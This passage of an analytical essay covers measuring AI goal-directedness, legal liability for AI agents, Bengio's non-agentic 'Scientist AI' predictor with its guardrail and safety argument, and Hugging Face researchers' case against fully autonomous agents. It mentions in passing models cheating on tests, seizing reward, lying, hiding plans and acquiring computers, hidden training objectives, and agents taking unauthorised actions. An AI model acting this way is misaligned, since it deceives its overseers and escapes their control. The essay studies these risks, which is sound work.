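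Another commenter pointed out that the whole system may want things in a concerning way even if the model inside it doesn't, much as Tallinn's "master program" would turn a planner into an agent. But a goal in the harness is much easier to correct than one in the model, which people can't easily edit.

Some evidence supports the first half of Soares's argument. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* tested models on small artificial tasks that measure qualities such as persistence and adaptability. Scores on one simple test of adaptability, based on developmental psychology, correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. These results are preliminary, and a general difference between strong and weak models could produce the same correlation. They also concern only the ability to adapt and don't show whose goal a model is adapting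 to reach.

Christiano's view was close to Soares's on one point. He thought a system that earns high reward in many different settings is especially likely to want reward, or something that usually goes with it. Models that cheat on tests look like weak examples of this. On present evidence, most of what a coding agent pursues comes from its prompt, but training has added some tendencies that the prompt doesn't always override.

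### Measuring how far a model pursues a goal

In the same discussion, one critic of Soares gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI could write novels that judges would prefer at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookshop. If AI could do this, he was 85% confident that a system "basically as tool-like as GPT-4" could. Another commenter objected that nobody knew how to measure "tool-like", and the disagreement was almost entirely about that. Researchers have since tried to measure something close to it.

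Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked how fully a model uses its abilities for the goal it has been given. Their score is

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{R-R_0}{R_c-R_0}$$

where $R$ is the model's average result, $R_0$ is the average result of random choices, and $R_c$ is what the model would achieve if it made full use of its abilities. Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. If random choices give 15 cm, full use of the model's abilities would give 17 cm, and the model's towers average 16.5 cm, its score is 1.5 divided by 2, or 0.75. A clumsy model can still score 1 if it does its best.

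To estimate $R_c$, the researchers tested each ability separately. In one task, a model could measure each block any number of times, with a random error of about 10% each time. They first asked the model only to estimate a block's height, then simulated the towers it would build with estimates of that quality and compared these with the towers it actually built. Every model took fewer measurements when the estimate was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once and built a poor tower.

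Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness on some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score measures a real property of the models. But all of them date from spring 2025 or earlier, and the study excluded models that reason at length because those models often invented the results of their own actions, so agents built on newer models may well be more persistent.

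A low score isn't necessarily reassuring, because Everitt and colleagues measured only how far a model pursues the goal in its prompt. A model that cut its measurements short might be weakly goal-directed, or training might have taught it to keep its answers brief, in which case it would be pursuing a different goal well.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined both a model's behaviour and its internals. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move one step at a time through small mazes towards a goal square, and compared its moves with the best possible ones. The model did worse in larger mazes with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

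They then removed the door but left the now useless key. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Another maze had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The model collected the key in 67% of runs, and reached the goal slightly less often than when there was no key (71% against 76%). The model may have learned from its training text that keys are usually worth collecting. By Dennett's test, the best way to predict its behaviour is to assume that it is trying to reach the goal but is biased towards collecting keys.

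Behaviour alone can mislead in two ways. A model may have a goal but fail because it lacks an ability, and a model with the wrong goal may behave well while that serves its purpose. So Arghal and colleagues trained small programs to read information from the model's internal activity. The programs recovered a rough map of the maze, including the positions of the model and the goal, and plans several moves long. The model's moves broadly fitted this map. The map and the longer plans were clearer before the model reasoned in writing, while the next move was clearer afterwards. This is better evidence that a system has a plan than seeing it reach the goal. It still doesn't prove that the model uses the map to choose its moves, because such programs can sometimes read information that the model itself doesn't use.

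In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard doubt that one can simply read off a system's goals. As Arghal and colleagues summarise it, the paper argues that measures based on behaviour fail when goals are vague or incomplete, when the system is uncertain, or when several agents interact. Most office work meets at least one of these conditions. A maze has one goal square, but a manager who asks an agent to "sort out the customer complaints" may not know exactly what counts as success, so it is hard to say afterwards whether the agent pursued that goal or another one.

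### Who answers for what an agent does

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their own agents had taken unauthorised actions against outside organisations. Calling such a system an agent need not excuse its makers, though people who insist that AI is a tool sometimes fear that it would. Margaryan cites a similar worry, that talk of machine agency hides the people who design and control the machines. The law has long held people responsible for the acts of agents. If a delivery driver injures someone through carelessness at work, the employer normally has to pay, even if the employer chose and trained the driver well. This liability doesn't depend on treating the driver as a tool. Aquinas's messenger, who is an instrument but also acts freely, is a much older example of an agent working for someone else.

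The comparison with employers isn't exact, because an employer's liability usually depends on a legal wrong by the employee, and a program can't commit one since it isn't a legal person. So courts have to find fault in what a person or company did, or apply a rule that doesn't require fault. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected what it took to be Air Canada's argument that the chatbot on its website was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer whom the chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares.

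California's Assembly Bill 316, now part of the Civil Code, also bars defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products whether or not they were careless. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer can't escape liability just because the defect appeared later, if it came from software or updates that the manufacturer still controlled. Where technical complexity makes a claim excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, provided the claimant shows that this is likely.

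The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and only individuals can claim under it. They can claim for death, injury, and damage to private property or data, but not for purely financial losses. The manufacturer may have to pay if a defect causes a coding agent to delete someone's family photographs. A traveller whose travel-booking agent books the wrong month has to rely on contract law or prove negligence.

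An employee also has his own reasons to be careful, since he can lose his job or be sued himself. A coding agent has no job or savings to lose, so any legal penalty has to fall on the people who build, sell or use it.

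## Designing AI systems to predict rather than act

Companies that must pay for an agent's mistakes have a reason to ask whether they need an agent at all. But people can follow the advice to build tools instead only if somebody knows how to train a very capable system that doesn't pick up goals during training, and how to stop its owners from turning it into an agent later. Yoshua Bengio leads a research programme on both problems.

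### An AI system modelled on a scientist

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed a "Scientist AI" that explains what it observes and estimates probabilities without pursuing goals. They think both of the main ways to train AI tend to produce unwanted goals. A capable enough system trained with reinforcement learning might get the most reward by seizing control of the reward itself. They compare this to a bear cub that does tricks for fish. Once it is a full-grown grizzly, it can take the fish from the trainer's hands and has no reason to do tricks. The other way is to train a model to continue human text. People have goals and sometimes lie to reach them, so the model may learn to do the same.

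They divide agency into three parts: intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the ability to act on the world. They argue that people could lose control of a system only if it had all three, so taking away one would remove most of the danger. A Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, has no goals and can act only by reporting probabilities.

They count a system as goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when nothing in the evidence requires it to. For example, a program that estimates as accurately as it can whether an X-ray shows a tumour has no such preference, but it would have one if its designers made missed tumours count double.

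The system would have two components. A world model would propose theories that might explain the data and give each a probability, and an inference machine would combine the theories to answer questions. Suppose one theory of a disease has a 70% probability and implies that a patient has a 90% chance of recovering, while a rival theory has a 30% probability and implies a 20% chance. The patient's estimated chance of recovering is $0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.2$, or 69%. The system never has to rely on one theory, which should make it less likely to be confidently wrong.

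Bengio and colleagues want such a system to help scientists choose experiments, check the actions that agents propose, and help researchers build more capable AI safely. They plan to adapt an existing model to do the checking in the short term, and to train a new kind of predictor from scratch in the long term.

### What the predictor learns from

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the long-term plan mathematically. The predictor takes a statement $y$ and some context $x$, and returns a probability, $Q(y\mid x)$. Training pushes this number towards

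$$P_n(y\mid x)=P_0(y\mid x,D_n)$$

Here $D_n$ is a fixed dataset of $n$ records. The prior, $P_0$, gives the probabilities assigned before seeing any data, and it favours simpler explanations. $P_n$ gives the probabilities an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power would reach from that prior and those records.

Ordinary language models learn from raw text. For this predictor, software would first turn the text into statements that are definitely true. It would record direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements as facts, and nearly everything else as something that somebody said. For example, the Flat Earth Society's false claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward would become the true statement that the society's website made this claim in 2025. A greeting such as "Hello!" would likewise become a true statement that somebody said it.

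The predictor needs a way to learn which claims are true if most of its records only report what people say. A second model, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that could account for the records. Whenever a record reports someone making a claim, one of the proposals has to be that the claim is true. If many researchers writing in different languages all report that a compound has some property, the simplest explanation is often that it does. A user can then ask how likely the claim is to be true, not just how likely people are to make it.

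Bengio and colleagues assume that the predictor will learn this distinction well enough to apply it in fields with few direct measurements, and they say this needs to be tested experimentally. It is a large assumption, because almost all the evidence in history or politics is testimony, and many sources may be repeating the same rumour. The records include the author, place and date, so the predictor could learn to discount unreliable sources, but it may often have to report high uncertainty.

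In this context, a predictor is "honest" if its answers, whether right or wrong, depend only on the prior, the data and the kinds of model considered, and never on the effects those answers would have.

### What "disinterested" means

A disinterested predictor has no stake in what its predictions cause. Under the rule Bengio and colleagues set for developers, no part of training may reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of the real, predicted or desired consequences of releasing its answers. The predictor may still learn about consequences, including those of its own answers.

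They also give a formal definition. Take any relabelling $\sigma$ of possible futures that leaves the past alone and swaps only futures that the prior treats as equally likely. A predictor is "consequence-invariant" if relabelling makes no difference to its answers:

$$Q(y\mid x)=Q(\sigma y\mid\sigma x)$$

Their example is a marker that moves one step left or right along a number line. The chance that it moves right is whatever the predictor announces, as long as the announced figure is between ¼ and ¾. Any forecast in that range therefore comes true, and a predictor with a goal could steer the marker. To bring it to +5, the predictor would announce ¾ whenever the marker was to the left of +5, for example at 3 or at −3. But left and right are interchangeable here, so for a marker at position $z$, a consequence-invariant predictor must satisfy

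$$Q(\text{right}\mid z)=1-Q(\text{right}\mid -z)$$

If it announces ¾ at 3, it must announce ¼ at −3, which pushes the marker away from +5, so it can't move the marker to +5 from every starting point.

It could still steer the marker to 0, by announcing ¼ at 3 and ¾ at −3, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say that more such symmetries give stronger protection. The gap could be serious, because worrying goals rarely have a mirror image. For example, it is hard to think of an equally likely future that one could swap with "the company keeps this system running" while leaving everything else unchanged.

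The ideal answers $P_n$ are provably consequence-invariant, but a real network only approximates them and will almost certainly fail the test at the start of training. The paper therefore applies the requirement to the training procedure, which must treat a predictor and its relabelled twin alike. An outsider who sees only the finished predictor's answers would struggle to confirm that its developers had met this requirement.

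### The predictor and its harness

The predictor only returns probabilities and keeps no memory between questions. Everything else happens in the harness, which Bengio and colleagues call a scaffold. The harness selects the questions, determines whether to search a database or run a simulation, and controls what to release. It must do this using explicit criteria that people have audited. Any goal the whole system needs also goes in the harness, where people can read it.

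The harness also contains a guardrail, which uses the predictor to estimate the harm each answer might do. Designers first specify a harmful event. The guardrail then compares the event's probability if the system releases the answer with its probability if the system gives no answer. It converts each probability $p$ to log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by more than a set limit. For example, a guardrail with a limit of 0.5 would block an answer that raises the chance of harm from 0.1% to 0.3%, because the log-odds would rise by about 1.1.

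Answers that each pass the check could still add up to a large risk. If each answer raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the effects accumulated, 1,000 answers would multiply the odds of harm by more than 20,000. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a total risk budget among the answers, but they leave the details to later work. The comparison also assumes that saying nothing is the cautious choice, which may not be true for a system that warns hospitals about dangerous drug doses.

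The guardrail can also check an agent. A harness could take an action proposed by an ordinary agent and use the predictor to estimate how likely that action is to cause harm. The whole system would then be an agent, even though the predictor is not.

### A forecast that causes a bank run

Some predictions change what they predict. Suppose depositors are nervous about a bank, and there is a 30% chance of a run this month if nobody publishes a forecast. The depositors trust the predictor, so they react to whatever it announces. In this invented case, they react as follows:

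| Published chance of a run | Chance of a run after publication |
|---|---|
| 2% | 2% |
| 15% | 15% |
| 30% | 50% |
| 99% | 99% |

The first problem is that the obvious forecast, 30%, makes itself wrong. Bengio and colleagues would have the harness look for a forecast $q$ that remains correct after publication:

$$q=Q\big(\text{run}\mid \mathrm{do}(\text{publish }q)\big)$$

The "do" marks publication as an action rather than evidence. Someone who heard that a good forecaster had announced 99% would conclude that the bank was already in trouble. But choosing to announce 99% changes only what happens next, not the bank's past lending, and the predictor has to learn to distinguish these two cases.

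Forecasts of 2%, 15% and 99% all satisfy the equation, so all three would be accurate, and accuracy can't decide between them. If the developers rewarded forecasters for small errors after the event, they would favour the worst forecast, 99%. The average squared error of a correct forecast $q$ is $q(1-q)$, which is about 0.020 at 2% but only 0.010 at 99%. A company that kept whichever version had made the smallest errors last year would therefore tend to keep versions that start bank runs, though nobody at the company wanted one. The rule about training forbids this selection. Developers may add the month's events to the data for a later predictor, but may not use them to pick the current one.

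Instead, the harness chooses which forecast to publish. With a written rule to prefer the accurate forecast with the least risk of harm, it would publish 2%. The guardrail would also block 99%, because publishing nothing leaves the chance of a run at 30%.

Sometimes no forecast would stay accurate once published. Suppose the central bank rescues the bank whenever the published chance of a run is 50% or more. The actual chance is 10% with a rescue and 80% without one. The most accurate whole-number forecast the harness could publish is 49%, which is still 31 percentage points too low, so publishing nothing would probably be better.

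In their earlier paper, Bengio and colleagues described another option, which is to ask what would happen if the predictor didn't exist or had no influence. They had in mind election forecasts that might sway voters. For the nervous bank, the answer would be a 30% chance of a run. That is true in the imaginary world, but publishing it in the real one would raise the chance to 50%.

Publishing 2% is clearly the right choice here, but it is made for its effect on depositors. Unlike Karnofsky's planner, this harness deliberately chooses its reports by their effects, though only among accurate forecasts. The proposal still requires a decision about the bank, but it puts that decision in a rule that a regulator could read, and somebody who had bet against the bank might write a different rule.

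### The safety argument

Even if the ideal predictor is safe, training might produce a flawed one whose errors happen to contribute to a disaster. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is very unlikely. They consider harms that require many coordinated errors, such as a system escaping human oversight. They call a predictor dangerous if it would raise the probability of such a harm above a chosen limit despite the guardrail.

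They sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by training error, so that the predictors in each band are about equally far from the ideal. Let $R$ be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let $C$ be the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction. At every stage of training, then,

$$\text{probability of a dangerous predictor}\le C\times R$$

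If $R$ were one in a million and $C$ were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000.

They expect $R$ to be tiny because a disaster requires so many errors of the right kind. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot could severely harm 100 users only by wrongly approving 100 critical replies to each. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is $0.01^{10{,}000}$, or $10^{-20{,}000}$. They expect $C$ to be modest because the training contains no signal about consequences, so it does not favour the dangerous predictors.

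The argument needs several assumptions:

- The prior and the data are neutral, so nobody has chosen them to make honest answers harmful.
- Training follows the rule against selecting predictors for their consequences.
- Dangerous predictors are rare in every band.
- Training doesn't greatly increase their share of any band.
- The guardrail would be good enough if the predictor were perfect.

The weakest point seems to be the claim that dangerous predictors are rare. The chatbot figure assumes that errors are independent, but a single misunderstanding could cause all 10,000 at once. For example, if 1% of predictors failed to recognise emotional dependence as harmful, about 1% would approve all of those replies. Bengio and colleagues say that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't require independence. But without independence, there is much less reason to believe that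 $R$ is tiny. They reply that a misunderstanding on that scale would tend to conflict with the predictor's other answers, and that training penalises such conflicts.

The theorem takes only a few lines to prove once one grants the limit on $C$, but the paper says that nobody can directly compute $C$ or $R$ in practice. $R$ is also hard to estimate by sampling, because the bands that matter are those with low error, and an untrained network almost never predicts well enough to fall in them. The theorem is therefore mainly useful for identifying the two quantities people need to argue about. For readers who reject the limit on $C$, the paper offers a simpler result. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the ideal one, and it is then as safe as the ideal predictor would be behind the same guardrail. That result does not show that any predictor developers could finish training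 would be safe.

The paper reports no experiments, and it lists what a method for turning raw text into records must achieve without providing a finished method. It does suggest some tests. Researchers could check whether a predictor gives consistent answers when they translate or rephrase a question, or when they ask whether a claim is true and then whether people make it. They could also search for dangerous predictors within a narrow band of training error. This search could refute the claim that such predictors are rare by finding many of them, but it couldn't prove the claim.

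### Loops, competitors and misuse

Bengio and colleagues themselves pointed out in 2025 that a user could turn the predictor into an agent with a loop like Tallinn's "master program". The predictor's honesty would not make that agent safe. If the loop uses the predictor to find what a capable agent would do next, and such an agent would hide its plans and acquire more computers, an honest predictor will predict those actions and the loop will carry them out.

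They reply that the guardrail should check every question and answer, and that the predictor doing the checking must be at least as capable as the system it checks. This protects against a careless user, or a customer who has access only through the company's service, but not against someone who has a copy of the predictor and can delete the guardrail. The later paper excludes the safety of agents built on the predictor and cases in which several predictors interact.

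Another objection is that a system that can't act will lose to one that can. Agents can run experiments and look things up, and competitive pressure also favours them. Bengio and colleagues answer that the harness can run experiments and look things up for the predictor. The harness may use a tool to answer the current question more accurately, and the predictor can learn from records of past tool use what a tool is likely to return. They also argue that a predictor trained on the new form of data can learn everything an ordinary language model would, so it could in principle be as capable, though they haven't tested this.

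That is a good answer to the worry that the predictor would lack knowledge, but a less convincing answer to the worry that it would lack skill. Today's agents get much of their ability on long tasks from reinforcement learning, and Bengio and colleagues concede that training the predictor this way would bring back the pressure they want to avoid. A company that follows their rule gives up a method its competitors use, so it would need some other advantage, such as customers who pay more for reliable probabilities.

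Honest answers can also help people do harm. Bengio and colleagues mention biological weapons, explosives and propaganda tailored to influence an election. They again rely on the guardrail, which would refuse to answer if the estimated chance of harm was too high. But designers have to specify the harm, and Bengio and colleagues concede in the 2026 paper that a definition that could withstand a determined search for loopholes would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI with human values. That paper's guarantee excludes deliberate misuse. The 2025 paper says that technical measures alone can't deal with these risks.

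A network might also develop an objective of its own during training, a possibility Hubinger and colleagues described. A predictor with such an objective could give sensible explanations while underestimating harm in just the cases that mattered. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer must state its reasons in words and the predictor assigns a probability to each one, so false reasoning should produce contradictions that training penalises. They accept that a network might hold information it never puts into words, and for that case they rely on the argument that dangerous predictors are rare.

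### Drawing the line at code

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the AI company Hugging Face, proposes a limit on what developers let a model control, however it was trained. The paper distinguishes five levels of control. The examples here apply them to the trip to Lisbon.

| Level | What the model decides | Who is in control | Example |
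|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | The person | It writes a description of Lisbon |
| Router | Which branch of the program runs | The person decides how things are done, the system when | It sends a request to the flight search or the hotel search |
| Tool call | Which function to run and with what inputs | The person decides what is done, the system how | It searches for flights on 9 May |
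| Multi-step agent | What to do next and whether to continue | The person decides what functions exist, the system which to use, when and how | It searches and books until the trip is complete |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | The system | It writes a program to get round a booking site's limits |

They oppose only the last level. At the first four, developers decide which code the system can use, so they can, for instance, block it from contacting outsiders. A system that writes and runs its own code could create a security breach its developers never foresaw, or override the controls meant to stop it.

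To support this, Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from research papers, marketing, industry surveys and news articles, and sorted the benefits and risks under 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They conclude that risks to people increase as users hand over more control. For example, an agent that can use its owner's bank account to shop can also empty it. Like Qi and colleagues, they warn that errors can cascade over many steps. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

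The paper is a reasoned survey of what people hope and fear, and it doesn't measure how often agents at each level cause harm. Its conclusion that full autonomy has no clear benefit is hard to reconcile with its analysis, in which efficiency and helpfulness can increase with autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues could answer that semi-autonomous systems already offer most of those gains, but they don't show that full autonomy adds nothing more.

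The line is hard to apply. Coding agents write and run new code, which puts them at the top level of the table. But the paper elsewhere defines full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", which might exempt an agent confined to an isolated computer. The ability to write new code is also an imperfect guide to danger. An agent that can write any program can do little damage on a machine with no network connection. Another that writes no code could ruin a company if it can call a "transfer money" function. A rule based on an agent's power to act, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score separately from autonomy, would handle both cases better.

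Mitchell and colleagues discuss two views that oppose their own. The first makes no distinction between levels of agent, which they think has caused much of the confusion. The second supports full autonomy because it might help researchers understand human intelligence, compensate for human error, or lead to general AI that could tackle climate change and hunger. They reply that even general AI should leave people some control, which is reasonable, but they don't specify how much is enough. In Anthropic's study, most testers approved a dangerous command that they could have refused.

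### What developers and governments would have to do

The two proposals restrict different things, so a system can satisfy one and break the other. A disinterested predictor would break Mitchell's restriction if it were placed in a harness that writes and runs code without approval. An agent that developers trained by rewarding results would satisfy Mitchell's restriction if it could use only an approved list of functions, but Bengio wants to avoid that kind of training. A cautious developer could adopt both restrictions.

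Developers would have to do much more under Bengio's proposal. They would have to rebuild their training data, train a new model without using its real-world results to improve it, define the harms to avoid, and let auditors inspect the rules in the harness. If they used the predictor to check an agent, they would also have to pay for a checker at least as capable as the agent. Under Mitchell and colleagues' proposal, developers would label each product with its level of autonomy, build reliable ways to override it, and find ways to verify that it stays within its limits. Most of this is ordinary engineering, but companies that sell coding agents would have to restrict a popular product.

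Bengio and colleagues call for legislation, regulation, legal incentives and international treaties, while Mitchell and colleagues ask for policies that preserve meaningful human oversight. Inspectors could enforce a limit on code fairly easily at large companies by looking at what the harness permits. Enforcing it against individuals would be much harder, because they can write their own harness for any model they can download. To enforce the rule about training, inspectors would need a company's data, its training code, its records of why it kept one version and discarded another, and a working example for comparison. Bengio and colleagues have described the requirements for a disinterested predictor but not a finished one, so governments could pay for the research now but couldn't yet require companies to use the result.
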